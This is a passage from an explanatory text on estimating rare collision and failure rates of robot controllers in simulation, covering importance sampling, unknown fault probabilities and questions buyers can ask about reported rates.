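The method also assumes that the paired trials and the additional simulated runs come from the same mix of conditions. Badithela and colleagues had to use downloaded models for the additional objects, and in the second test the average simulated score was 0.77 for these objects and 0.82 for copies of the real ones. The difference could be chance, or the downloaded objects could be harder to grasp. Similarly, if a site runs its paired trials on quiet mornings and its simulations at peak load, a correction calculated from the morning trials might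 not fit the peak.

The method doesn't work for very rare violations. If the real rate is one in a million, 100 paired trials will almost certainly contain no violations in either the simulated or the real runs. Every difference is then zero, so the formula gives an error of zero. By the $3/n$ rule, the simulator could still be missing a violation in up to 3% of runs, which is 30,000 times the one-in-a-million rate. Adding pairs lowers this limit only slowly, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that robot-arm tests often have 10 to 60 real trials.

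### Making rare violations frequent

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulated runs needed to estimate a rare violation. The tester makes its causes more frequent in the simulator and then gives each run a weight that corrects for the change. The searches described earlier find failures without giving a rate, whereas these weights turn a count of failures into one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

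Here $x_i$ stands for the conditions in run $i$, $p(x_i)$ is their real probability, $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the modified simulator, and $c_i$ is 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a radio outage at a busy crossing occurs in one run in 10,000, and 2% of runs with an outage end in a collision. If nothing else causes collisions, the collision rate is two per million runs. With ordinary simulation, the tester would need about 50 million runs to see 100 collisions, which would give a standard error of about 10% of the rate.

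The tester instead switches on an outage in half of all runs. In 10,000 runs, there are now about 5,000 outages and 100 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 0.000002$$

This is the correct rate of two in a million, with the same standard error of about 10%, from one five-thousandth of the runs.

Making every fault ten times as frequent and dividing the collisions by ten, instead of using the weights, can give the wrong failure rate. If a collision requires two independent faults at once, it becomes 100 times as frequent, so dividing by ten overstates the rate tenfold. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that probabilities from an accelerated process may be misleading.

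The tester also has to know which conditions to make more frequent. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failures from earlier versions of the same controller, which failed more often. They concentrated their test runs on the starting conditions where the network predicted failure was likely. For the humanoid, 15,000 of these runs were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. This works only if the finished controller fails in similar ways to the earlier versions.

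Long runs are harder because the weights multiply from step to step, as they do in Dejavu. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, address this by letting the choice of disturbance depend on the current state. A warehouse simulator might then make message loss more likely only when two trucks are close together. On four test systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary simulation and earlier importance sampling methods.

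### When the true probabilities are unknown

Calculating the weights requires the real probability of each trigger. If the radio outage in the example actually occurs in one run out of 1,000, the real collision rate is 20 in a million, ten times the estimate. The tester can't detect this error from the simulation, because they switched on the outages themselves and would see about 100 collisions whatever the real outage rate is.

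Site records may not be enough to determine the outage rate. If they cover 5,000 comparable runs without an outage, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of six runs with an outage per 10,000. Because 2% of outages at the crossing end in a collision, the collision rate could be as high as 12 per million runs. The tester should report this range or just the 2% figure, which a site with a different radio network can multiply by its own outage rate without new simulations.

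Importance sampling can also miss a cause of failure that the tester did not make more frequent. Suppose sudden brake failure causes one more collision per million runs, raising the true rate from two to three in a million. In 10,000 runs, the tester will almost certainly see no such collision and will report two in a million. In about one study in 200, such a collision will happen in a run without an outage. That run has a weight of about 2, so it adds 200 in a million to the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct on average over many studies but too low in nearly every one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the same danger when their network underestimates the risk from some of the conditions that lead to failure.

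A partial remedy is to keep some ordinary runs alongside the modified ones and to make each known hazard more frequent in turn. This doesn't help with causes of failure that the simulator doesn't include, because reweighting the runs can't account for events that have zero probability in all of them.

### Questions to ask about a simulated failure rate

Suppose a supplier reports "fewer than one collision per million runs, with 95% confidence". A buyer could ask:

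1. What counts as a collision, and does the simulator log one when a controller deliberately steers into another robot?
2. How long is a run, and how many robots does it include? One collision in a million five-minute runs is 0.12 per 10,000 operating hours for the simulated fleet, and a larger fleet on the same floor may have many more.
3. How many independent runs were there, how many collisions did they contain, and did anyone change the controller or extend the test along the way?
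4. Does the 95% cover only the limited number of runs, or also the difference between the simulator and the site?
5. How many paired trials support the figure, did any of them contain a violation, and did they cover the busiest hours and heaviest loads?
6. Where do the probabilities of faults and human mistakes come from, and what is the collision rate if they are ten times higher?
7. Which causes of collisions does the simulator leave out?
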